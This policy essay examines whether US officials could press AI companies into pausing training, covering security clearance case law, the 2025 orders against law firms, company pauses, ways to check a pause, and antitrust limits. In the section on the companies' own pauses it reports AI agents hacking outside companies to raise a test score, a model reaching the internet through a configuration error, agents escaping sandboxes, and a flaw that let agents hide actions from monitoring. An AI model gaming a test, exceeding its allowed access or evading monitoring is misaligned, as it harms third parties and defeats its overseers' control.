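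Anthropic waited 18 months for its Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The clearance let the company support classified national security projects. None of the three measures that Judge Lin reviewed in August 2026 suspended the clearance, although the Pentagon had called Anthropic a threat to its supply chain.

The Pentagon can invalidate a facility clearance, which stops the company from bidding for new classified contracts or receiving new classified information, except what it needs to finish essential work. If the Pentagon revokes the clearance altogether, which an official can do in an afternoon, the company has to find a sponsor and go through the vetting again, which can take more than a year.

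### Why courts hold back

Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine repair base in Washington State after the Navy refused him a security clearance because he had not disclosed some criminal convictions and had admitted to problems with alcohol. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews the dismissal of federal employees. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board could not decide whether the Navy had been right to refuse the clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. To grant one, an agency has to predict whether a person might give away secrets, and he thought outsiders lacked the expertise to check that prediction.

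The Court only had to interpret a statute on federal employment, but Blackmun also wrote more generally about the president's control of secrets, as the *Yale Law Journal* article *Security Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* explains. Lower courts have relied on that wider language. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, and then fired him. Lee said the real reasons were his race, his national origin and something he had said. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2024 that it could not review even those constitutional claims. Katsas wrote that opinion and the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic.

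An essay in the *Stanford Law Review* symposium *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* argues that *Lee* closed a route to court that the Supreme Court had left open in *Egan* and in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims. The Washington court still lets people challenge how an agency reached its decision, however. In 1993 it heard a claim by federal employees that vetting questions violated their privacy and their right against self-incrimination. In 2012 it allowed an FBI employee to argue that a colleague had triggered a review of his clearance with a knowingly false report.

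An AI company in California might prefer to sue in its home state, where Ninth Circuit precedent applies. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990), the Ninth Circuit accepted that courts can hear serious constitutional challenges to clearance decisions, though the employee lost. *Egan* concerned a person's clearance, but the president controls a company's access to secrets in the same way, so judges would probably show similar deference to decisions about facility clearances.

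### The orders against law firms

On 25 February 2025 Trump told intelligence agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who had prosecuted him. On 6 March he issued a much broader executive order against Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and he later issued similar orders against four other firms. The orders suspended the clearances of the firms' employees, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and made government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms*.

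One of the firms, Paul Weiss, promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, and Trump withdrew the order against it. Other firms settled before he issued orders against them. Together they promised free work worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Associated Press's *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026). These settlements are weak evidence of what a clearance threat can achieve alone, because a large firm whose corporate clients hold government contracts probably had more reason to fear losing those clients than losing its clearances.

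Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and all four won. The judges found that Trump had punished the firms for the clients and lawyers they had taken on. According to The Texas Lawbook, the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, later told the appeals court that one Perkins Coie lawyer had received a clearance on 12 February 2025 after an exhaustive individual review. Trump's order suspended it along with everyone else's at the firm, including the clearances of lawyers about to serve as military reserve officers.

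### SentinelOne and Mark Zaid

Chris Krebs ran the federal cybersecurity agency CISA until November 2020, when Trump fired him for saying that the presidential election had been secure. By 2025 he was an executive at the security software company SentinelOne. On 9 April that year, Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs, revoked his clearance and called for suspending clearances at organisations associated with him, including SentinelOne, according to CNBC's *Former cybersecurity agency chief Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump targets him*.

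SentinelOne replied the same day in *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025). It said it would cooperate with any review, that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, and that it expected no material effect on its business. But a week later it announced that Krebs, a senior executive, was leaving, which it called his personal decision. Krebs said he wanted to fight the investigation and accused the government of going after "corporate interests and corporate relationships", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Former CISA director Chris Krebs vows to fight back*.

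Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer, had held a clearance for more than two decades. In 2019 he represented the intelligence official whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump called Zaid a "sleazeball" and suggested someone should sue him for treason. On 22 March 2025 Trump told agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid and 14 other people. The agencies did so without investigating Zaid or letting him reply. He could no longer read a complaint he had helped a client file, and he turned new clients away.

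Zaid sued on 5 May. On 23 December Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to stop enforcing the memorandum against Zaid. The government said in January 2026 that it would obey the order while it appealed, but that intelligence agencies might try to revoke his clearance again for new reasons (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*).

| Target | Trump's order, 2025 | Response | Trial court ruling, 2025 |
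|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | 6 March | Sued | Won, 2 May |
| Paul Weiss | 14 March | Settled | None |
| Mark Zaid | 22 March | Sued | Won an injunction, 23 December |
| Jenner & Block | 25 March | Sued | Won, 23 May |
| WilmerHale | 27 March | Sued | Won, 27 May |
| Susman Godfrey | 9 April | Sued | Won, 27 June |
| SentinelOne | 9 April | Cooperated; Krebs left | None |

These victories came quickly by the standards of litigation, but slowly for anyone trying to save a training run. The judge temporarily blocked parts of the order against Perkins Coie within six days, but the firm waited eight weeks for a final ruling. Zaid waited nine months for an injunction.

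### Retaliation and the clearance decision

No judge in these cases decided that a particular lawyer deserved a clearance. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that courts may not review an agency's judgement of whether someone can be trusted with secrets. But nobody had made such a judgement about Zaid. Agencies had followed an instruction from Trump, who cited the "national interest" but did not mention national security. Ali therefore concluded that he could review why the government had denied Zaid the usual procedure. He found that the only reason was Zaid's work for whistleblowers and other clients opposed to the government.

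Ali also found that the government had probably violated Zaid's right to a fair procedure, partly because officials had insulted him in public. The Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had issued a press release accusing him and others of having "abused public trust for political purposes". She later agreed in an interview that the revocations had been "fun". A company would have much less evidence for a similar claim if an official sent it a routine letter and said nothing to the press.

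The government wants the appeals court to reject this distinction between the decision and the procedure. In March 2026 the Justice Department told the court it was dropping its appeals against the four law firms, then reversed itself the next day without explanation. The court heard those appeals and Zaid's on 14 May. The government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, argued that judges could not review a revocation even if the president had made it because of someone's religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*.

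Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. Kambli said no court could stop it and named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the remedies, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. His position has some logic, since agencies' power to make clearance decisions comes from the president. But it would leave the 1993 and 2012 decisions with very little effect, and the three judges hearing the appeals have to follow those decisions.

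No ruling from the court was publicly known by early December 2026. *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reports that in November Clement still spoke of the opinion as yet to come, and thought the administration might go to the Supreme Court if the judges split.

Even if Zaid and the firms win, an official could avoid Trump's mistake by ordering a proper review. Suppose she suspends an AI company's clearance, asks investigators to examine its security and receives a report that thieves could probably steal its model weights. The report would also be a plausible reason to doubt that the company can protect classified documents. The company might have an email in which she offered to restore the clearance in return for a training pause. That email could help in a retaliation case if the company could show that she was punishing its speech. But under *Lee*, a judge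 in Washington might refuse to consider whether the report was a pretext.

### What an AI company would lose

None of the 2025 orders concerned AI training. An official would have difficulty using a clearance to stop a training run, because a developer doesn't need a clearance to train a commercial model.

| Activity | If the company's facility clearance is suspended |
|---|---|
| Classified contracts | No new ones; existing work stops unless the agency considers it essential |
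| Joint testing with agencies | Classified tests stop; unclassified ones can continue |
| Threat intelligence | Secret briefings stop; unclassified warnings can continue |
| Unclassified government work | Can continue under separate approvals |
| Commercial training | Continues on the company's own or rented computers |

An official whose aim is safety should worry about the second and third rows. Government nuclear specialists have tested Claude in a classified setting for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A developer shut out of such tests would keep training but know less about its own model, and it would miss secret warnings about foreign hackers trying to steal its weights. Without cleared staff, it would also have trouble finding out why its model had met the classified benchmark for the government's voluntary review.

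The money at stake is small for most developers. In the earlier invented example, a six-week pause had an expected cost of $400 million. Suppose the company sees a 30 per cent chance that refusing will cost it its clearance for nine months, and ignores goodwill. It would pause only if its classified work brought in more than

$400 million ÷ 0.3 ÷ 0.75 ≈ $1.8 billion a year

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. Even a company certain to lose its clearance if it kept training would pause only if its classified work brought in about $530 million a year. The true threshold is higher, because a company that stops doing the work also saves the cost of doing it.

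A developer with no classified work has nothing for an official to suspend. It might still care about getting a clearance if it had spent a year being vetted and was hoping for its first classified contract, but complying would mean giving up a model it was already training in exchange for business it didn't yet have.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft train their own models and also run computers that hold government secrets. If their clearances were suspended for long, they could lose an important line of business, but intelligence agencies would also lose some of their own computing. These companies would suffer most from a suspension, but they know they are also the hardest for the government to suspend.

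The same companies rent chips to AI developers, so an official might threaten a cloud provider's clearance unless it stopped renting to a developer that refused to pause. Losing the chips would interrupt the training run directly, unlike suspending the developer's own clearance. The provider might comply if the developer was worth less to it than its classified business, though Amazon and Google have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

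## Whether a pause won by pressure would hold

If a company agrees under one of these kinds of pressure to stop a training run, the halt has to begin before the run finishes and last until the company has fixed whatever worried the official. Officials have sometimes got results within days, but never in a case about the dangers of training a model.

### How quickly officials got results

| Case | What officials wanted | Time until conduct changed | Obtained? | How long it lasted |
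|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel prices, 1962 | Withdrawal of a price rise | About 72 hours | Yes | About a year, until selective rises |
| Virus research, 2014 | A halt to some experiments | Same day for new federal funding | Largely | Three years and two months |
| Pentagon ultimatum, February 2026 | An end to Anthropic's limits on military use | Anthropic refused after two days | No | – |
| Export-control order, June 2026 | No foreign access to two models without a licence | Under five hours from the letter | Yes | 19 days for Fable 5 |
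| GPT-5.6 request, June 2026 | A launch limited to approved customers | One or two days after Altman told staff | Yes | 13 days |

The times are not strictly comparable because nobody has published the date when the White House first approached OpenAI. The best comparison is from 12 June, when officials tried both a request and an order on Anthropic and only the order worked. Officials who already have a suitable power may therefore save time by using it first, though they may have no such power over training.

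Engineers can save the weights and stop a run the same day, so most of the delay would come from executives deciding whether to agree. In the February case, the only refusal in the table, officials wanted Anthropic to permanently give up a limit it had publicly defended. A six-week training pause would be temporary, like the GPT-5.6 preview, but far more expensive.

Officials got what they wanted in four of the five cases. If the five were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 28 to 99 per cent. They are not a random sample, because journalists and historians write about confrontations and may never hear of an official who asked quietly, was refused and let the matter drop. The table can therefore show that pressure sometimes works within days, but not how often it does.

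### The companies' own pauses

Training pauses that companies chose for themselves are better evidence of how long a halt might last. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several between July and December 2026.

| Company | What stopped | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To secure its research systems after an attack by its own agents | Two weeks |
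| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Incidents involving its own agents | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A model had reached the internet | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | To meet a higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks |

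The attack behind the first pause took place in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into outside companies to try to raise their score. The companies included Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on models it meant to release and was holding back its largest planned run while it continued smaller-scale training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research.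 It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause on 31 August. It had stopped using some of the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for other ways out of its research systems. The agents escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

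Anthropic's delay to pretraining was due to last until January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company acted "proactively", without any incident or credible concern that one had occurred.

There is no public evidence that officials asked for any of these pauses, though officials may have influenced them. The Associated Press linked the September pause to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. After such incidents, a company has an obvious reason to look careful, even if no official asks it to pause.

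The companies stopped mainly to improve their own security and alignment, and decided for themselves when they had done enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now describes pausing internal training as one way the company paces its work. An official could probably get a similar pause if she asked a company to fix something specific, such as poor protection of its weights. She would have more trouble if she feared what the finished model could do, because the company could improve its security in a few weeks and resume training without making the model any less capable.

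### Checking that training has stopped

OpenAI ended its 11-day September pause on 1 October, but its post about the restart, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, is dated 23 October. An official who relied on public announcements would have thought the pause was still in effect for three weeks after it ended. Judging from the post's date alone, she might then have thought it had lasted 33 days. OpenAI may have told the government sooner.

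What she needs to check depends on what the company promised to stop.

| Promise | What the company could still do | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining of the next model | Improve existing models by reinforcement learning, test designs at small scale, prepare data | Job records from the largest clusters |
| No reinforcement learning on the best models | Pretrain a new model | Job records and the history of saved weights |
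| No run above a set amount of computation | Run many smaller jobs | Records of every run, added up |
| No training at all | Serve customers and have AI agents write code for the next run | Access to every data centre, including rented ones |

A company that keeps the narrowest promise in the table may lose less than six weeks of progress from a six-week pause. Its researchers can use the time to find a better design or cleaner data, so the delayed run could produce a stronger model than it would have in November.

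A limit on the size of a training run is also easy to avoid if it applies to each run separately. A company could train a model to just below the limit, save the weights and begin a "new" run from them. The promise should therefore cover all the computation that has gone into a set of weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses this cumulative measure, which includes any later fine-tuning.

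An inspector inside the company could check most of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares his proposed embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes station in banks, and wants them to examine training processes as well as finished models. He wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

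Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give such evaluators access. But thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are getting less than the employee-like access they were promised, because the companies are protecting trade secrets. An evaluator who cannot see the next model's code might still be able to see whether a large computing job is running, which is enough to verify a simple halt.

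Even evaluators with good access may have to take the company's word for some things. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for safety, found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This matters because OpenAI gave a security repair as its reason for ending its September pause.

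The official could also ask to see a company's safety documents before a training run begins. Altman said in September that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. From the safety case, she would at least know what the company planned to train and what it thought could go wrong.

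A pause is easiest to check if the company switches off its training chips altogether, because the shutdown would show on the electricity meter. The company would resist, since it could otherwise use the chips to serve customers.

### When a rival keeps training

A company that has paused will watch its rivals closely. Axios described AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

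The earlier invented example can show how this happens. A six-week pause cost a company $200 million if its rival also paused and $600 million if the rival kept training. Suppose that $400 million of the larger loss is business that moves to the rival. Suppose also that each company that keeps training creates a small risk of a serious accident, which would hurt both companies because customers would lose trust and Congress might pass harsh laws. That risk costs each of them an expected $250 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

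| | B pauses | B keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: −200, B: −200 | A: −850, B: +150 |
| A keeps training | A: +150, B: −850 | A: −500, B: −500 |

If B pauses, A loses $200 million by pausing and gains $150 million by continuing to train. If B keeps training, A loses $850 million by pausing and $500 million by continuing to train. Either way, A is $350 million better off if it keeps training. B faces the same choice, so both keep training and lose $500 million each, although each would have lost $200 million if both had paused.

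An official could change the outcome by making each company expect a penalty of more than $350 million if it continues. A 40 per cent chance of losing $1 billion would be enough. But she has to threaten both companies. If she threatens only A, it pauses and loses $850 million, while B keeps training and takes A's customers. That would remove half the accident risk at the expense of the company that complied, and A would have a strong reason to resume as soon as her attention moved elsewhere.

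The companies could also hold each other to a pause without her help if each promised to stop for as long as the other did. That works only if they can see each other's training runs, which they normally can't. Tech Trenches mocked an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. It said the pledge "never has to be kept" because one of the rivals would never slow down.

Both companies did pause alone in 2026, however, although on these figures neither should have. Pausing may have hurt them less than the figures assume. An 11-day halt probably moves few customers, and a company that has just had an accident gains more than its rivals do by preventing another. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day its delay made headlines, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Longer delays seem to set a company back more. According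 to the same post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

A real pause would also have to include Google, Meta and xAI, and American officials would worry about China. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-week American pause would use up 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of that size.

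### The exchange of September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted AI companies to accept embedded evaluators, and companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wanted governments to seek similar limits with authoritarian states. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and warned that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

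Altman agreed that development needed pacing, but thought companies could start without an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The disagreement arose partly because they were discussing different measures. A company can write safety cases or hire an auditor without consulting its rivals, but a joint limit on how fast they all improve their models requires competitors to agree.

By 14 September Trump had rejected calls for guardrails, writing that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported. David Sacks thought companies were free to slow down but should expect no antitrust waiver. A company could therefore pause alone at its own expense, but companies that agreed to pause together would risk prosecution.

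Others thought the companies should not set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

Both sides had moved somewhat by December. Two weeks after dismissing guardrails, Trump signed the White House accord. Anthropic, which had said that pacing did not mean halting training, delayed its own pretraining. The companies also asked the government to do more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation with five elements, including limits on how quickly companies may use AI to build its own successors. According to Tech Trenches, he wanted Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new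 model for that purpose. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. The administration had not publicly changed its position on antitrust.

### Why official encouragement does not protect an agreement

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to limit production usually break it, and a joint training pause could look like such an agreement.

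Official approval does not necessarily help, as oil companies learned in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940). In the early 1930s a glut of crude oil from East Texas drove down the price of petrol, and small refiners without storage sold their surplus for whatever they could get. The major oil companies arranged to keep this cheap petrol off the open market. Each bought the surplus of one or more small refiners, known as its "dancing partners". Officials running President Roosevelt's recovery programme had encouraged efforts to stabilise prices, and the companies said the government knew about the arrangement.

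The Supreme Court upheld the companies' convictions. Justice William Douglas wrote that it would make no difference if government employees had known about the buying programme and "winked at" it. Congress had provided a way for companies to get immunity through formal approval, which these companies had not obtained. An AI company that joined a pause because a White House adviser encouraged it would be in much the same position.

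The companies would answer that they wanted to prevent accidents, not raise prices. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978 from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price and argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors may not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition is dangerous. Courts are more tolerant of joint safety standards that leave companies free to compete, so an agreement to pass the same security inspection before training would carry less legal risk than an agreement to stop for six weeks.

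US antitrust enforcers have also treated an agreement to delay a technology as a restraint of trade. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced smog. The companies settled without admitting they had broken the law.

An official can avoid much of the antitrust risk by asking each company separately. Companies can legally make the same decision, even for the same reason, as long as they don't agree on it with each other. But if the official tells Anthropic that OpenAI will pause if Anthropic does, and then takes Anthropic's answer back to OpenAI, a court could find that the two companies agreed through the official.

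A friendly Justice Department could decline to prosecute, but prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so the companies would also have to trust the next administration to do the same. States could sue, and so could customers, who can recover three times their losses.

### Section 708 and how long it would take

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers companies a lawful way to coordinate, because it gives them a defence against federal and state antitrust claims if they help to develop or carry out a voluntary agreement under government supervision. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so the section might cover a pause intended to prevent attacks on power grids or hospitals, even though the Act's title makes it sound ill-suited to stopping production and officials have normally used the section to increase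 supplies.

The procedure is much slower than a telephone call.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds a possible direct threat to national defence | Days |
| That official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission, and gets the attorney general's approval to approach companies | At least 10 days |
| The official announces a meeting in the Federal Register | At least 7 days beforehand |
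| The companies draft an agreement at meetings that antitrust officials attend, with a full transcript | Probably weeks |
| The official certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would do | Probably weeks |

The two fixed waiting periods come to 17 days if they run one after the other. The agency also needs published rules for such agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already has some, which might save months of rulemaking.

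The Covid pandemic is the best guide to how long these agreements take to put in place. President Trump delegated the power to make them for medical supplies on 27 March 2020, and an agreement on producing and distributing the supplies took effect 143 days later, on 17 August. That is more than three times as long as a six-week AI pause, even though it was an emergency and almost everyone wanted more masks and ventilators.

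The defence also covers what companies do while they develop an agreement, if they follow the procedure. An official could therefore seek a quick pause by asking each company separately to hold its next large run for a few weeks, and use that time to start the section 708 process. Companies would still be free not to sign the resulting agreement, which can last up to five years and be renewed. The agreement would deal with the rivals problem better than private promises could, especially if it gave the companies a right to inspect each other's compliance through evaluators.

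She would need the attorney general's consent at two points, and an administration that had told companies not to expect an antitrust waiver seems unlikely to give it. The Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating the same companies, would also be involved.

### Whether officials should use informal pressure

The legal scholar Tim Wu defended informal pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that warnings and private meetings can work better than rules when an industry is changing quickly, as AI is, because officials who regulate too soon may write the wrong rule and be unable to change it. Amodei similarly wants companies to work on voluntary standards in parallel with legislation, because passing laws takes time. Wu's argument is strongest for a short pause, because officials can learn more about the risk as a pause continues and so have less excuse for not writing a rule.

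Some judges also regard informal pressure as an ordinary part of government. When the Supreme Court heard *Murthy* in March 2024, Justice Elena Kagan, a former White House lawyer, said that officials encourage the press not to publish things "literally thousands of times a day". A strict ban on such pressure would prevent an official from calling a company about a danger she had just learned of.

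Jerry Brito answered Wu in a 2014 article on agency threats and the rule of law, arguing that such threats let officials escape the procedures that hold them to account. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that supports AI safety, made much the same complaint about the order against Anthropic. He thought the government was entitled to recall dangerous models, but in a CNN interview reported by Gold, he called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless."

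The two launches of June 2026 illustrate what he meant by personalised. Anthropic got an order, while OpenAI got only a request about a model that officials considered equally capable. The known jailbreak in Fable 5 may have justified the difference. But without a published standard for both companies, outsiders cannot tell whether officials were responding to the risk or favouring one company.

A telephone call also leaves no record for later officials to learn from. If a company pauses and nothing goes wrong, nobody can say whether the pause prevented an accident or wasted six weeks. An official could reduce this problem by later publishing her request, her reasons and the date she expected the pause to end. The date matters because reversible measures can last a long time when nobody has to renew them, as the 2014 halt to virus research did.

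People who want slower development have criticised the lack of a system too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an organisation that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' summer pauses were "a good first step", but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A pause that an official wins privately from one company would meet none of his conditions.

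The most serious objection for someone who cares about safety is that officials can use the same tools to make AI less safe. Within four months, officials acted against Anthropic for limiting its model too much, and then for not safeguarding a model enough. *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?* (Calvert, 2026) reports an April poll in which 77 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the government pressing technology companies for unrestricted use of their products for mass surveillance. The poll was commissioned by FIRE, which campaigns against such pressure, and people are more likely to express concern when a question mentions mass surveillance.

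Officials can also use these tools to protect themselves from scrutiny. In the same article, Calvert describes *Rosado v. Bondi*, in which a federal judge found in April 2026 that two former senior officials had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing Facebook and Apple to remove a group and an app where people shared sightings of immigration agents. In May the judge barred the government from using "formal or informal" action to keep them offline. A company that pauses training at an official's private request makes it a little more normal for that official's successor to make a demand like this.
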